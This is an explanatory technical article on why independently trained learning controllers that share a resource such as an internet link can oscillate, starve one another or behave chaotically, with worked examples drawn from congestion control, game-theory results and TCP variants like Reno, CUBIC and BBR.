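# When independently trained learning controllers share one infrastructure

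## What does it mean for learning controllers to share one infrastructure?

A controller is software that repeatedly measures a system and adjusts something in it to reach a goal. Some controllers follow rules that engineers wrote, while others learn their behaviour through training. Developers usually train and test a learning controller on its own, then release it into a system where other people's controllers are already running.

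Two companies might share an internet link that can carry 100 megabits per second, with a video service sending a film to one household and a games company sending an update to the household next door. Each company uses its own software to decide how fast to send, a job known as congestion control. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control* (Jay, Rotman and colleagues, 2019) describes the feedback this software uses. The receiver acknowledges each packet of data that arrives, and the sender uses these acknowledgements to work out how long packets are taking and how many have gone missing. The sender typically gets no information about how many others are using the link, what software they run, or how much the link can carry.

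If the two companies together send more than 100 megabits per second, the excess waits in a buffer, a queue at the entrance to the link, and delays grow. Once the buffer is full, packets get lost. The film's sender may therefore see delay and loss that the games company caused, and vice versa. The two share an infrastructure in the sense that both draw on one limited resource, and each company's actions change what the other measures and how much capacity it can get.

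A controller's policy is the rule that turns its observations into an action. A hand-written policy might be "speed up a little while packets get through, and slow down sharply when one goes missing". A learning controller got its policy from training or is still adjusting it from experience.

### How training produces a policy

Reinforcement learning is a common way to train a policy for this kind of task. The software tries actions, receives a numerical score called a reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that increase the reward. Aurora, the congestion controller that Jay and colleagues built, is an example simple enough to follow step by step.

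Aurora divides time into short intervals and holds the sending rate fixed within each. It computes three numbers from the acknowledgements: how fast delay is rising or falling, how the current average delay compares with the lowest average so far on that connection, and the ratio of packets sent to packets acknowledged. A small neural network with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units takes a short history of these numbers and outputs a single number. An output of 1 raises the sending rate by 2.5%, an output of −1 lowers it by about 2.4%, and outputs further from zero change it more.

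An untrained network's outputs are close to arbitrary. What gives them a direction is the reward, which for Aurora is

10 × throughput − 1000 × latency − 2000 × loss,

with throughput in packets per second, latency (delay) in seconds and loss as a fraction of the packets sent. Suppose a link can carry 300 packets per second, and a sender fills it exactly, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and no loss. The reward is 3000 − 100 = 2900. If the sender pushes harder, throughput stays at 300, because the link has no more to give, but the queue might lift the delay to half a second and the loss to 5%. The reward then falls to 3000 − 500 − 100 = 2400. Over many simulated runs, the training algorithm alters the network's internal weights so that actions with better consequences become more likely. It also has to count consequences that arrive late, since a burst of packets now may cause losses several intervals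 afterwards. When Jay and colleagues set the weight on future rewards to zero, training failed to produce a useful policy.

Aurora was trained in a simulator with a single sender, on links whose capacity, delay, queue length and random loss varied from run to run, so it never shared a link with another sender during training. Its reward also has no term for other senders' throughput.

### Frozen or still learning, trained alone or as a team

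A frozen policy is one that no longer changes once deployed. Aurora's policy is frozen after training in the simulator. It still reacts to new observations by picking a new rate every interval, but the mapping from observations to actions stays fixed, so the same recent history will always lead to the same decision, or at least to the same odds of each decision.

Other controllers keep learning while they work. PCC Vivace tries small changes in its sending rate, estimates which direction improves a utility score made up of throughput, loss and changes in delay, and adjusts the rate in that direction. *Unleashing Automated Congestion Control Customization in the Wild* (Cohen, Gloukhenki and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial system that adds a second, slower learner. Every 10 to 20 minutes, a cloud service adjusts Vivace's settings, including how heavily loss and delay count in its utility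 score, and measures whether the service's own goal, such as fast game downloads, improves. The controller therefore changes its sending rate within fractions of a second and its objective over hours. At the other extreme, *PolicyCache* (2026), a working Linux prototype, learns within a single data flow.

An engineer can test a frozen policy once against another controller on the same link and expect the result to hold while conditions stay similar. A policy that keeps learning may change in response to the other controller, and if both keep learning, each is adapting to a policy that is also changing.

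Independent training means training a controller without access to the other controllers it will meet in use, usually because a different developer makes them. A controller trained alone and then installed on a million machines will mostly meet copies of itself, but it has not trained with those either. An organisation that owns every controller on a system can instead train them jointly. Jay and colleagues give the example of a datacentre, where one operator can see the whole network and reward its overall performance. In *PACIFISTA*, a study of control apps for mobile networks, Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) point out that joint training takes coordination, which may be missing in a market where many vendors publish individually trained apps. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, claim more broadly that today's AI systems are "developed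 and tested in isolation".

### What "stable" means

Suppose the film has the 100-megabit link to itself when the game update begins. The system converges if the two sending rates move towards some pair of values and stay close to them. *Metrics for the Evaluation of Congestion Control Mechanisms* (Floyd, 2008), a reference document for internet engineers, describes one way to time this, which is to measure how long two connections that start with 100/101 and 1/101 of the link take to come within a chosen margin of equal shares, such as 55% and 45%.

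Oscillation is repeated swinging of a rate, a price or any other quantity. Engineers often treat stability as the absence of large swings, and they measure it by the standard deviation of a sender's rate divided by its mean. TCP, the internet's long-standing transport protocol, halves its sending rate in response to congestion and then raises it again, which produces a constant sawtooth. A system can have settled and still show a modest sawtooth around a steady average. A system is unstable when it fails to settle. It may have large oscillations that last or grow, collapse suddenly, or become chaotic, meaning that it follows fixed rules but tiny initial differences grow until long-range prediction fails. Floyd cautions that one sender's rate may vary a great deal simply because it is adapting correctly to other traffic that comes and goes, so it is best interpreted alongside measurements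 of the whole link.

Sending rates can be steady and still be very unfair. If the film holds 99 megabits per second for an hour and the update gets 1, the update is suffering starvation, which means getting almost none of the shared resource for a long time. This split may even be a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no participant gains by changing only its own, since an equilibrium need not be fair or efficient. The split would be an equilibrium if the update's sender could only add to its own losses by speeding up and the film's sender had nothing to gain by slowing down.

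### What "fair" means

The usual score for fairness is Jain's index. For n users, it is the square of the sum of their shares, divided by n times the sum of the squared shares. If the film gets 80 and the update gets 20, the shares add up to 100, and the square of that is 10,000. The squared shares, 6,400 and 400, add up to 6,800, which is multiplied by 2 for the two users to give 13,600. The index is 10,000 / 13,600, or about 0.74.

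The index is 1 when all users get equal shares, but its minimum depends on the number of users. When k of n users share equally and the rest get nothing, the index is k/n. With two senders, the lowest possible score is therefore 0.5, and 0.74 is only about halfway between the minimum and 1. If nine of ten senders share equally and the tenth gets nothing, the index is still 0.9, so an average score close to 1 does not rule out starvation. Floyd also lists the product of all users' throughputs as a fairness measure. This product is zero if any user gets nothing.

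Jain's index rates a given division of the resource but doesn't specify which division to aim for when users differ in what they need from the network. Two standard goals are max-min fairness and proportional fairness. Max-min fairness makes the smallest share as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. A division is proportionally fair if, under a switch to any other feasible division, the users' percentage gains and losses would add up to zero or less.

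On a single link with two similar senders, both rules give each sender 50. They give different results on two links in a row, each carrying 90 megabits per second, with one long connection that crosses both and one short connection on each. Max-min fairness gives all three connections 45. Proportional fairness gives the long one 30 and the short ones 60 each, because a megabit for the long connection uses capacity on two links. This raises total traffic from 135 to 150. Moving from the equal split to the proportional one reduces the long connection's rate by 33% and raises each short connection's rate by 33%. These percentage changes add up to more than zero, so the equal split is not proportionally fair.

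Engineers have not settled which is right. Floyd notes that there is no clear consensus on fairness between connections that cross different numbers of congested links. Floyd also records a more basic objection from Briscoe, who argued that equal rates are the wrong goal and that the cost each user's actions impose on others should count instead.

### Four settings

On *internet links*, senders share the link's capacity and the buffer in front of it, and each sender's controller adjusts its sending rate. Operating-system developers, large content companies, specialist firms and university groups build these controllers.

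In *mobile networks*, control apps share one operator's radio equipment and spectrum. An app may adjust how much spectrum a class of users receives, how strongly a base station transmits, or whether the station is on. Equipment makers, operators and independent software firms write the apps, and the O-RAN Alliance, an industry consortium, sets standards that let one operator run several vendors' products together. Apps that act on timescales between 10 milliseconds and 1 second are called "xApps", and slower ones are called "rApps".

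In *ad auctions*, bidders compete for the same advertising slots, often while a web page loads. Each controller adjusts how much to bid and how quickly to spend a budget. The advertising platforms build many of the bidders, and specialist firms build others for advertisers.

In *financial markets*, trading programs share the order book, the running list of offers to buy and sell. Each program adjusts the prices, sizes and timing of its orders. Banks, funds and specialist trading firms build these programs, generally in secret from one another.

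Learning controllers carry live internet traffic today. Cohen and colleagues at Compira Labs report operating theirs for six years, including a deployment in Southeast Asia in which each server delivered more than 200 million TikTok videos a day. In *Learning Production-Optimized Congestion Control Selection for Alibaba Cloud CDN*, Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2025) report more than a year of live use for a system that learns which of several existing controllers to apply. Both accounts come from the operators themselves. Neither system uses a neural network to set the sending rate directly. Aurora does, but its published tests used simulated and emulated links. When Meta AI released mvfst-rl, it wrote in *Open-sourcing mvfst-rl, a research platform for managing network congestion with reinforcement learning* that it knew of no such reinforcement-learning system in production.

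Mobile operators are at an earlier stage with apps from outside firms. In July 2025 AT&T (2025) announced the first third-party rApp to optimise an operator's live network. According to TelecomTV's *What's up with… Verizon, Deutsche Telekom, ETSI* (2026), Verizon will install Ericsson's controller platform across the United States to run multiple rApps. Telecompaper, in *Verizon commences roll-out of AI RAN optimisations through Ericsson Intelligent Controller*, expects the first deployments before the end of 2026. Ericsson says its AI products for network optimisation make more than 100 million inferences a day across 11 million cells. An inference is one run of a trained model, which may set a parameter itself or only pass a forecast to a hand-written rule. The figure therefore shows that trained models are in daily use, but not how many are learning controllers in the full sense. Brach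 del Prever and colleagues used testbeds rather than live networks to study clashes between apps.

Learned bidding is common in advertising. Google's Smart Bidding, for example, uses machine learning to set a bid for each auction. In finance, Hammond and colleagues report that groups of advanced AI agents already trade million-dollar assets, though such groups are still relatively rare. Outsiders can't easily tell how common trained policies are among trading programs, because firms guard their methods. Researchers who want to watch several learning traders interact mostly have to build a simulated market.

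## Why can controllers that work alone fail together?

Controllers can fail together for several reasons, some unrelated to learning. The simplest is that each controller reacts to the same surplus or shortage as if it were the only one reacting.

### Too many controllers correcting one gap

Suppose a link carries 100 megabits per second. In every period, each controller on the link measures the unused capacity and adds k times that amount to its own sending rate. If the senders have together gone over 100, the unused capacity is negative, and each controller cuts its rate by the same rule. With N controllers, the total rises by Nk times the unused capacity, so

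unused capacity next period = (1 − Nk) × unused capacity now.

The gap shrinks only if this multiplier lies between −1 and 1, which means that Nk has to be below 2.

With k = 0.8, the multiplier for a single controller is 0.2. Starting from an empty link, it leaves 20 megabits unused after one period, 4 after two and 0.8 after three. For two controllers the multiplier is −0.6, so they oscillate but settle. A gap of 40 becomes an overload of 24, then a gap of 14.4, then an overload of 8.6. For three controllers the multiplier is −1.4, so the swings grow. A gap of 10 becomes an overload of 14, then a gap of 19.6, then an overload of 27.4. On a real link the swings would eventually stop growing, since no sender can go below zero, but the link would keep alternating between overload and idleness.

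A developer who tests this controller alone has no reason to lower k. Solo tests would favour k = 1, which fills the link exactly in one step, but two controllers with k = 1 swing forever. Dividing k by the number of senders would fix the problem, but a sender typically doesn't know that number. A very small k is safer but slower. With k = 0.001, a thousand controllers settle, but one controller alone on an empty link needs nearly 700 periods to fill half of it.

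The rule also does not correct unfairness. Suppose two controllers with k = 0.8 start at 60 and 0. The unused capacity is 40, so each adds 32, reaching 92 and 32. The total is now 24 over capacity, so each subtracts 19.2. They eventually settle at 80 and 20. Because both always make the same adjustment, the difference of 60 never shrinks. If the first had started at 100, there would have been no unused capacity, and the second would have been starved at zero indefinitely even though the system was stable. To close the difference, a rule must make the larger sender cut back more than the smaller one, as additive increase with multiplicative decrease does.

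### Acting on old measurements

So far the controllers have known the unused capacity immediately. If their measurements are one period old, the limit on Nk falls from 2 to 1. A single controller with k = 0.8 still settles, but starting from an empty link it now overshoots by as much as 76 megabits. Two controllers, which used to settle, diverge. If the measurements are two periods old, the limit is about 0.62, and even the single controller fails to settle. This happens because, during the delay, the controllers keep reacting to unused capacity that their earlier adjustments have already taken up.

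For systems that adjust continuously, this condition applies to a disturbance u that changes at a rate of −b times its value Δ seconds ago. The disturbance dies away only if bΔ is below π/2, or about 1.57. On a shared link, b would be the combined strength of all the controllers' reactions, so doubling the number of controllers reduces the safety margin as much as doubling the delay.

In *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, Itkin (2026) applied this condition to a different problem, an institution that punishes misbehaviour late, and then simulated 240 agents facing such an institution. Itkin counted a population as running away if more than 40% of its agents chose the most extreme behaviour at some point in the second half of the run. When agents followed a simple threshold rule, misbehaving more when the alarm was low, none of the 50 simulated populations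 ran away without delay, but 96% did with a delay of 8 steps or more. Among populations that learned from past punishments, 10% ran away without delay and 66% did with a delay of 20 steps. Populations whose agents drew their actions from fixed odds never ran away.

Itkin concludes that reacting to stale signals creates the danger, and that learning partly protects against it. The numbers come from a model of punishment, so we can infer little about internet links from them. The distinction between reacting and learning is still useful, because a frozen policy is easily confused with Itkin's fixed odds. A frozen congestion controller still reacts to delay and loss, so freezing it does not remove the danger of reacting to stale signals.

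### Learners as each other's environment

Learning adds another problem. Q-learning, one of the oldest reinforcement-learning methods, estimates the long-run reward for each action in each situation and corrects the estimate after every experience. Proofs show that a single learner's estimates approach the right values given enough experience of every action, but they assume that the environment's rules don't change.

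Suppose the film's sender learns that 50 megabits per second causes no loss while the game update is using 40. The update's sender then learns to use 70. The film's sender now has a wrong estimate, and correcting it changes the conditions under which the update's sender learned to use 70. Each learner's environment includes the other learners' policies, so it changes whenever they learn, which researchers call non-stationarity. If the other policies are all held fixed, the environment stops changing in this way, and the single-learner proofs may apply again.

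Yamaguchi (2025), in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect in a simulation where agents had to reach one goal on a square grid. The agents coordinated well only on small grids with few agents. Near the edge of that region, coordination repeatedly formed and collapsed during training, and the learners' prediction errors fluctuated strongly. Yamaguchi attributes this to the drift that each agent's updates cause for the others. The evidence is indirect here because all the agents shared one neural network and one store of experience, which separately built controllers would not.

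### A limit on what any rule can guarantee

A better learning rule may not solve the problem. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) found a limit that applies to a very wide class of rules, called "uncoupled" rules. Under an uncoupled rule, the way a player changes its strategy may depend on everyone's current strategies and its own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. Independently trained controllers usually fit this description, since a developer seldom knows the reward that a competitor used.

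Hart and Mas-Colell proved that, for certain families of games, no uncoupled rule of the kind they studied reaches the Nash equilibrium in every game, even though each game has exactly one equilibrium and the games may be almost identical. Under these rules, strategies change continuously in time, smoothly and without randomness, and each change depends on the current strategies and not on any further memory. The proof also requires the equilibrium to be stable in the sense that small disturbances shrink exponentially. It does not assume that players are rational, or even that they try to improve their payoffs.

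One of the paper's examples has three players in a ring. Each has two options and wants to choose differently from the next player. In the only equilibrium, all three choose at random with equal odds. Suppose only player 1 drifts, to odds of 51 to 49. A slight change to player 3's payoffs alone gives a second game whose equilibrium is this exact position. A rule that works for both games must leave player 1 at rest there in the second game. But the rule can't use player 3's payoffs to set player 1's move, so it must leave player 1 at rest in the original game too. The same goes for the other two players, so no player's drift directly corrects itself. As a result, the growth rates of small disturbances add up to zero. Stability would require them all to be negative, which is impossible if they add up to zero.

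This rules out a universal guarantee, but it doesn't predict that any given pair of controllers will fail. Hart and Mas-Colell list families of games in which uncoupled rules do reach equilibrium. Real controllers also fall outside the theorem because they update in steps, keep some history and often act partly at random. *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, a later paper by Hart and Mas-Colell, shows that random experimentation, combined with memory of the last two periods, is enough to reach an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, provided the game has one. This works as a form of search, and the result doesn't guarantee that the search is quick.

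*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) dropped the requirement that rules be uncoupled. It constructed a two-player game in which no deterministic rule that stays at rest at every equilibrium can converge to the equilibria from all starting points. Convergence here means that some single quantity keeps falling until the players reach an equilibrium. The game is unusual because its equilibria form a closed ring. For games with isolated equilibria, the paper gave a rule that does converge, but it requires computing an equilibrium first, and no fast general method for doing so is known. So full knowledge of everyone's payoffs would help less than one might expect.

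### Cycles and chaos

Learners that fail to settle may cycle instead. *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, 2005) describes a game in which two players take turns choosing "keep" or "send". Player 2 does best to match player 1's choice, while player 1 does best to do the opposite of player 2, so if each keeps switching to its best response, their choices cycle. The game has one equilibrium with unchanging strategies, in which player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12.

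Zinkevich and colleagues proved that value iteration, the calculation at the core of Q-learning, never converges to that equilibrium from a standard starting point. The estimated values of the actions don't contain enough information to recover the right probabilities, because different games with different equilibria can produce identical estimates. In tests on randomly generated games with ten states, three actions and simultaneous moves by both players, every version of the method failed to converge on 26% of the games. One version settled into a repeating cycle of policies about 99% of the time. These results are for the calculation run with both players' rewards as inputs, not for live Q-learning programs that adapt to each other.

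Controllers that learn together may also behave chaotically. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, simulated two players of rock–paper–scissors who gradually shift towards moves that have done well. If a tie is worth nothing, the players' strategies circle the equilibrium in a regular pattern. If a tie gives one player a small gain and the other an equal loss, some starting points lead to chaos, while others arbitrarily close to them lead to regular motion. Neither player's strategy settles in either case.

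Learning can fail to settle in many different games. In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) randomly generated two-player games with 50 moves for each player. Learning tended to settle when one player's gain was the other's loss and both players forgot the past quickly. It tended to cycle or turn chaotic when their payoffs were unrelated and both had long memories. In the chaotic cases, payoffs changed sharply in bursts, with quiet spells between them.

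Galla and Farmer's players add up past payoffs without averaging them, so a long memory also magnifies small differences between moves and makes the players' choices more extreme. This may explain why the effect of memory here seems to contradict Itkin's finding that learning from past punishments has a calming influence. The outcome in Galla and Farmer's model depends on the ratio between the speed of forgetting and the strength of the reaction. It is also unclear how much a randomly generated game resembles a network or a market, since both are highly structured.

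Routing games are much closer to shared infrastructure. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, studied a very large population choosing between two routes, each of which gets slower in proportion to its traffic. After every round, travellers raise the probability of the cheaper route using a standard learning rule, multiplicative weights. If all of them learn at the same speed, the share x on route 1 becomes

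x / (x + (1 − x)e^(a(x − b)))

in the next round. Here b is the equilibrium share, and a is the learning speed multiplied by the amount of traffic. Let b be 0.3 and start with 40% of travellers on route 1. With a = 5, the share goes to 29% and then 30%. With a = 12, it goes to 17%, 50%, 9% and 55%.

Near equilibrium, each round multiplies a small deviation by 1 − ab(1 − b). As with the multiplier 1 − Nk for the shared link, the system settles only if the subtracted term is below 2. The value of a grows with traffic, so software that is stable on a quiet day can become unstable on a busy one with no change to its code. Bielawski and colleagues proved that the system reaches an equilibrium if all travellers learn slowly enough, and becomes chaotic if the routes differ and all travellers learn fast enough. Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues proved in *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) that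 automated ad bidders can also be chaotic.

Fast learners in the routing game don't reach the equilibrium, even though it has the lowest possible total cost. *The route to chaos in routing games* (2019) gives the game's "price of anarchy", the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost, as exactly 1, so an analysis of equilibria alone would find no problem.

### What the positive results cover

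The theory also has substantial good news, much of which rests on regret, the difference between the cost of what a learner did and the cost of the best single action it could have stuck to throughout. A no-regret rule pushes the average regret per round towards zero whatever the other participants do. This guarantee suits independently built controllers because it needs no information about the others. Multiplicative weights has the guarantee if the learning rate shrinks over time, but the travellers in Bielawski and colleagues' model do not have it because they keep their learning rate constant.

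If every controller uses a no-regret rule, their average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. In such an equilibrium, no controller would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action while the others kept playing as before. This condition is weaker than Nash equilibrium, sometimes much weaker. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) constructs no-regret learners that end up playing only actions for which some alternative is better no matter what the others do. But in routing games with very many small participants, the two kinds of equilibrium coincide, and no-regret learners spend almost every round close to a Nash equilibrium.

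Another reassuring case is the potential game, in which one common score improves whenever any participant changes its action to its own advantage. The score cannot improve forever, so participants who move one at a time, or in small enough steps, eventually settle. Routing games belong to this class. Larger simultaneous steps can overshoot. Each of the three controllers with k = 0.8 would have reduced the gap if it had moved alone, but together they overshot. According to *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, the usual convergence guarantees require dividing the learning rate by the largest possible congestion, which makes participants in a large population very unresponsive, the same trade-off as choosing k = 0.001.

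There are few favourable cases outside potential games. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) mentions two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss or one side has only two actions. Even in these games, convergence depends on the learning rule. The rock–paper–scissors players, for example, circle endlessly.

### How a good average hides bad moments

Many of these guarantees apply only to averages over time. In the routing game, Bielawski and colleagues proved that each route's average share of travellers and average cost approach their equilibrium values even when the system is chaotic. Travellers in the chaotic system are still worse off than they would be at equilibrium.

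A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the cost of route 1 is 0.7 times its share of the traffic, and the cost of route 2 is 0.3 times its share. At equilibrium, 30% of travellers use route 1, and both routes cost 0.21. If the share on route 1 instead alternates between 10% and 50%, its average is still 30%, and the average cost of each route is still 0.21. But when the share is 10%, those travellers face a cost of 0.07 and the other 90% face 0.27, which averages 0.25 per traveller. When the share is 50%, half face 0.35 and half face 0.15, which also averages 0.25. The average cost per traveller is 19% higher than at equilibrium because each route's cost is highest when it carries the most travellers.

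Sato and colleagues found a milder version of the problem. Their rock–paper–scissors players earn the equilibrium payoff on average, but their payoffs vary more from step to step than they would at equilibrium, so a risk-averse player would prefer the equilibrium. Whether a good average is enough depends on what the controllers share. It may be enough for an advertiser who cares only about total sales over a month, but not for a video call, which cannot use capacity that was free ten seconds ago.

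The final policy from a training run can also be exploitable even when the average policy over the run is not. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives the example of matching pennies, where one player wants two coins to match and the other wants them to differ. Under a learning rule called fictitious play, each player picks the best reply to the opponent's past average. Each choice is completely predictable, so an opponent could fully exploit it, but the average over all steps approaches the unexploitable 50–50 mix. A developer who freezes and deploys the last version gets the predictable policy. *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games* (2026) lists several newer learning rules that make the latest strategy converge in certain classes of games.

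### Partners unlike those met in training

Two policies can each be excellent and still fail together, even after both have stopped learning. Hu and colleagues (2020), who studied coordination between separately trained agents, illustrate this with a lever game. Two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating, and they get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. A pair that trains together will usually settle on one of the nine and score 1 every time, but which one they settle on is down to chance. If two players from different pairs have each learned one of the nine at random, they match only one time in nine and average 0.11. They would have scored 0.9 if both had chosen the tenth lever, the only one that stands out.

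Hu and colleagues found the same problem in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. Agents that scored very well with their training partners scored far worse with agents from other runs of the same training method. Each run had produced its own conventions for what a hint means.

Controllers on a shared link have conventions too, even if nobody chose them. One controller may have learned to slow down as soon as delay rises, and another to wait until packets are lost. Each could share a link fairly with copies of itself, but if the two shared a link, the first would keep giving way to the second. Hand-written rules can clash in the same way, but engineers can read them, whereas a trained convention is spread across a neural network's weights. A controller that trained alone, like Aurora, has no convention for sharing, and another sender may behave unlike anything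 it met in training.

### When everyone reacts at once

The last mechanism is correlated response, in which many controllers react to one signal in the same way at the same time. If a thousand controllers each pause in 10% of periods in response to unrelated local conditions, usually between 80 and 120 will pause in a given period, which barely affects the system. If they all run the same policy on the same signal, all thousand will pause together in 10% of periods and none will pause in the rest. The average is 100 per period in both cases, and a test of any single controller would give the same result.

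Controllers most obviously respond alike when they run identical software, but different products may also do so if their developers used similar training data or rewards. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, include herding by trading agents among the patterns in a hypothetical smart electricity grid. Their scenario identifies a risk but does not measure how often it occurs.

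Diversity should help, but only if controllers respond to different signals or respond to the same signal in different directions. In one simulation, Bielawski and colleagues included 999 types of traveller, with different starting habits and learning speeds that varied sevenfold. The system was still chaotic. All the types watched the same two route costs and moved towards whichever route had just had the lower cost.

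The table lists the mechanisms, with the symptom an operator would be likely to notice.

| Mechanism | Typical symptom | Does it require learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Combined overreaction | Swings that appear or grow as controllers are added | No |
| No correction of differences | Steady but unequal shares, possibly starvation | No |
| Delayed measurements | Swings at settings that would otherwise be stable | No |
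| Mutual adaptation | Cycles, chaos, or policies that never stop changing | Yes, by at least two participants |
| Incompatible conventions | Good results with copies, poor results with other products | No, but training can create conventions that nobody wrote |
| Correlated response | Sudden joint surges or withdrawals | No, but similar training can cause it |

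## How did hand-written congestion controllers learn to share, and where do they fail?

Engineers wrote most of the internet's congestion controllers by hand, so these controllers show which failures can occur without learning. In October 1986, the data rate between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40, according to Zhang's *An Evaluation of BBR and its variants* (2019). Van Jacobson responded by proposing a common rule for how senders speed up and slow down, and TCP adopted it.

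### What a congestion controller sees and sets

A connection usually crosses several links, and the one with the least spare capacity is its bottleneck. The sender must judge conditions there from acknowledgements alone. The round-trip time (RTT) is the time between sending a packet and receiving its acknowledgement, including any wait in the bottleneck's buffer.

Many controllers set a congestion window instead of a rate. The window is the maximum number of packets that can be in flight, meaning sent but not yet acknowledged. A controller sends about one window per RTT, so its rate is roughly the window divided by the RTT.

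The bandwidth-delay product (BDP) is the bottleneck's capacity multiplied by the RTT when the buffer is empty. If the capacity is 100 megabits per second and that RTT is 40 milliseconds, the BDP is 500 kilobytes, or about 333 packets of 1,500 bytes. With fewer packets in flight, the link is idle part of the time. With 666, the link is full, and the extra 333 packets wait in the buffer and double the RTT to 80 milliseconds. If the buffer holds only one BDP, it drops any further packets.

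### Why the rule evens out shares

TCP Reno, an early and widely deployed version of TCP, adds one packet to its window every RTT and halves the window when a packet is lost. Suppose the film has 80 of the link's 100 megabits per second and the game update has 20 when the buffer overflows. Both halve their rates, to 40 and 10, then climb at the same speed until the link is full again at 65 and 35, which shrinks the gap from 60 to 30. The next two cycles end at 57.5 and 42.5, then about 54 and 46. Over the three cycles, Jain's index rises from 0.74 to 0.92, 0.98 and 0.99.

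Chiu and Jain (1989), in *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance*, explained why this works. They compared rules of the form

new rate = a + b × old rate,

with one pair of constants for speeding up and another for slowing down. Senders in their model get a single bit of feedback, which tells them whether the link is overloaded. Multiplying every rate by the same number leaves Jain's index unchanged, while adding the same amount to every rate raises it. Subtracting equal amounts undoes that gain, which is why the rule for unused capacity never closed its gap of 60. If senders speed up by multiplying and slow down by subtracting, the gap grows.

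Chiu and Jain proved that, for senders that receive only this one bit, the decrease must be multiplicative and the increase must include an added amount. A purely additive increase reaches equal shares fastest. Larger steps reach them sooner but cause larger swings afterwards.

Chiu and Jain's proof assumes that all senders follow the same rule and receive the same signal at the same time. In *Extended Analysis of Binary Adjustment Algorithms*, Gorinsky and Vin (2002) call the assumption of uniform feedback well known and unrealistic. Chiu and Jain also cautioned that senders may not converge when feedback reaches them at different intervals or with very different delays.

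Round-trip time (RTT) matters because Reno adds its packet once per round trip. At a loss rate of p, a Reno connection's rate is roughly proportional to 1/(RTT × √p), so with equal loss, half the RTT gives about twice the rate. Some later variants magnified this advantage. *Fifty Shades of Congestion Control* (Turkovic, Kuipers and Uhlig, 2019) cites a calculation for HighSpeed TCP in which a connection with an RTT x times smaller gets x^4.56 times the bandwidth, so half the RTT would give about 24 times the bandwidth.

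Small differences in the loss signal can also make sharing unequal. In *Starvation in End-to-End Congestion Control*, Arun, Alizadeh and Balakrishnan (2022) simulated two Reno connections that differed only in how their receivers acknowledged packets. One receiver acknowledged every packet, and the other waited for up to four, which made its sender transmit in bursts. Bursts are more likely to overflow a nearly full buffer, so the bursty connection lost more packets, and the smooth one got 2.7 times as much throughput.

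### TCP-friendliness and its limits

Reno's rate formula gave engineers a norm for other controllers. A controller is TCP-friendly if it takes roughly no more bandwidth than a Reno connection would at the same loss rate and RTT. A video-calling program, for example, can measure both, compute the permitted rate and stay near it without copying Reno's sawtooth. *Contracts* (Agarwal, Arun and Seshan, 2025) describes such arrangements as contracts, in which senders communicate their fair share through a signal they can all observe, which for Reno is the loss rate.

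TCP-friendly controllers recover slowly from loss on fast, long links. A link with a capacity of 10 gigabits per second and a round-trip time of 100 milliseconds has a bandwidth-delay product of about 83,000 packets. If Reno halves its window from that size, it regains one packet per round trip and needs nearly 70 minutes to recover. A controller that recovers sooner takes more bandwidth than Reno would at the same loss rate, so it isn't strictly TCP-friendly.

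The norm also protects Reno from newcomers, but not the reverse. TCP Vegas, which uses delay as its congestion signal, slows down when the buffer starts to fill, while Reno keeps speeding up until the buffer overflows. Vegas is therefore starved of bandwidth when it shares a link with senders that wait for losses, and Zhang explains its limited use this way.

### How CUBIC and BBR read congestion

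CUBIC, the default controller in Linux, also waits for losses, but it recovers faster than Reno. It cuts its window by 30% after a loss and then sets it to

w_max + 0.4 × (t − K)³,

where w_max is the window at the time of the loss, t is the number of seconds since then, and K is the cube root of 0.75 × w_max. The window grows fast at first, levels off near its old size and then speeds up again. On the 10-gigabit link, CUBIC is back at its old window after K = 40 seconds. Its growth depends on time rather than on round trips, which reduces the advantage of a short RTT.

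BBR, which Google introduced in 2016, estimates the bottleneck's bandwidth and the RTT without a queue. Its bandwidth estimate is the highest delivery rate over the last ten round trips. In one round trip out of eight, it sends 25% faster to check for spare capacity, and in the next it sends 25% slower to drain any queue. Its RTT estimate is the lowest recent measurement. If no lower value appears for ten seconds, BBR cuts its traffic to four packets in flight for about 200 milliseconds to let the queue empty. It normally keeps at most two estimated BDPs in flight, and its first version, BBRv1, largely ignores packet loss.

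How CUBIC and BBR share bandwidth depends heavily on the size of the buffer. CUBIC fills the buffer regardless of its size, while BBR limits its packets in flight based on its estimates of bandwidth and round-trip time. When the buffer is small, BBR's extra packets cause losses, which slow CUBIC down but not BBRv1. When the buffer is large, CUBIC can queue far more packets than BBR's limit allows.

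Mishra, Tiu and Leong (2022), in *Are we heading towards a BBR-dominant Internet?*, turned this reasoning into equations for one connection of each kind. Their predictions were within 5% of BBR's measured throughput over a large range of buffer sizes. Tang (2024), in *BBR Fairness Evaluation Using NS-3*, simulated the same contest. The table gives the equations' solutions beside Tang's results.

| Buffer size in BDPs | BBR's share by the equations of Mishra and colleagues | Result in the simulation by Tang |
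|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Outside the model's range | BBR dominated |
| 1.5 | 75% | BBR dominated |
| 3 | 50% | The two took turns |
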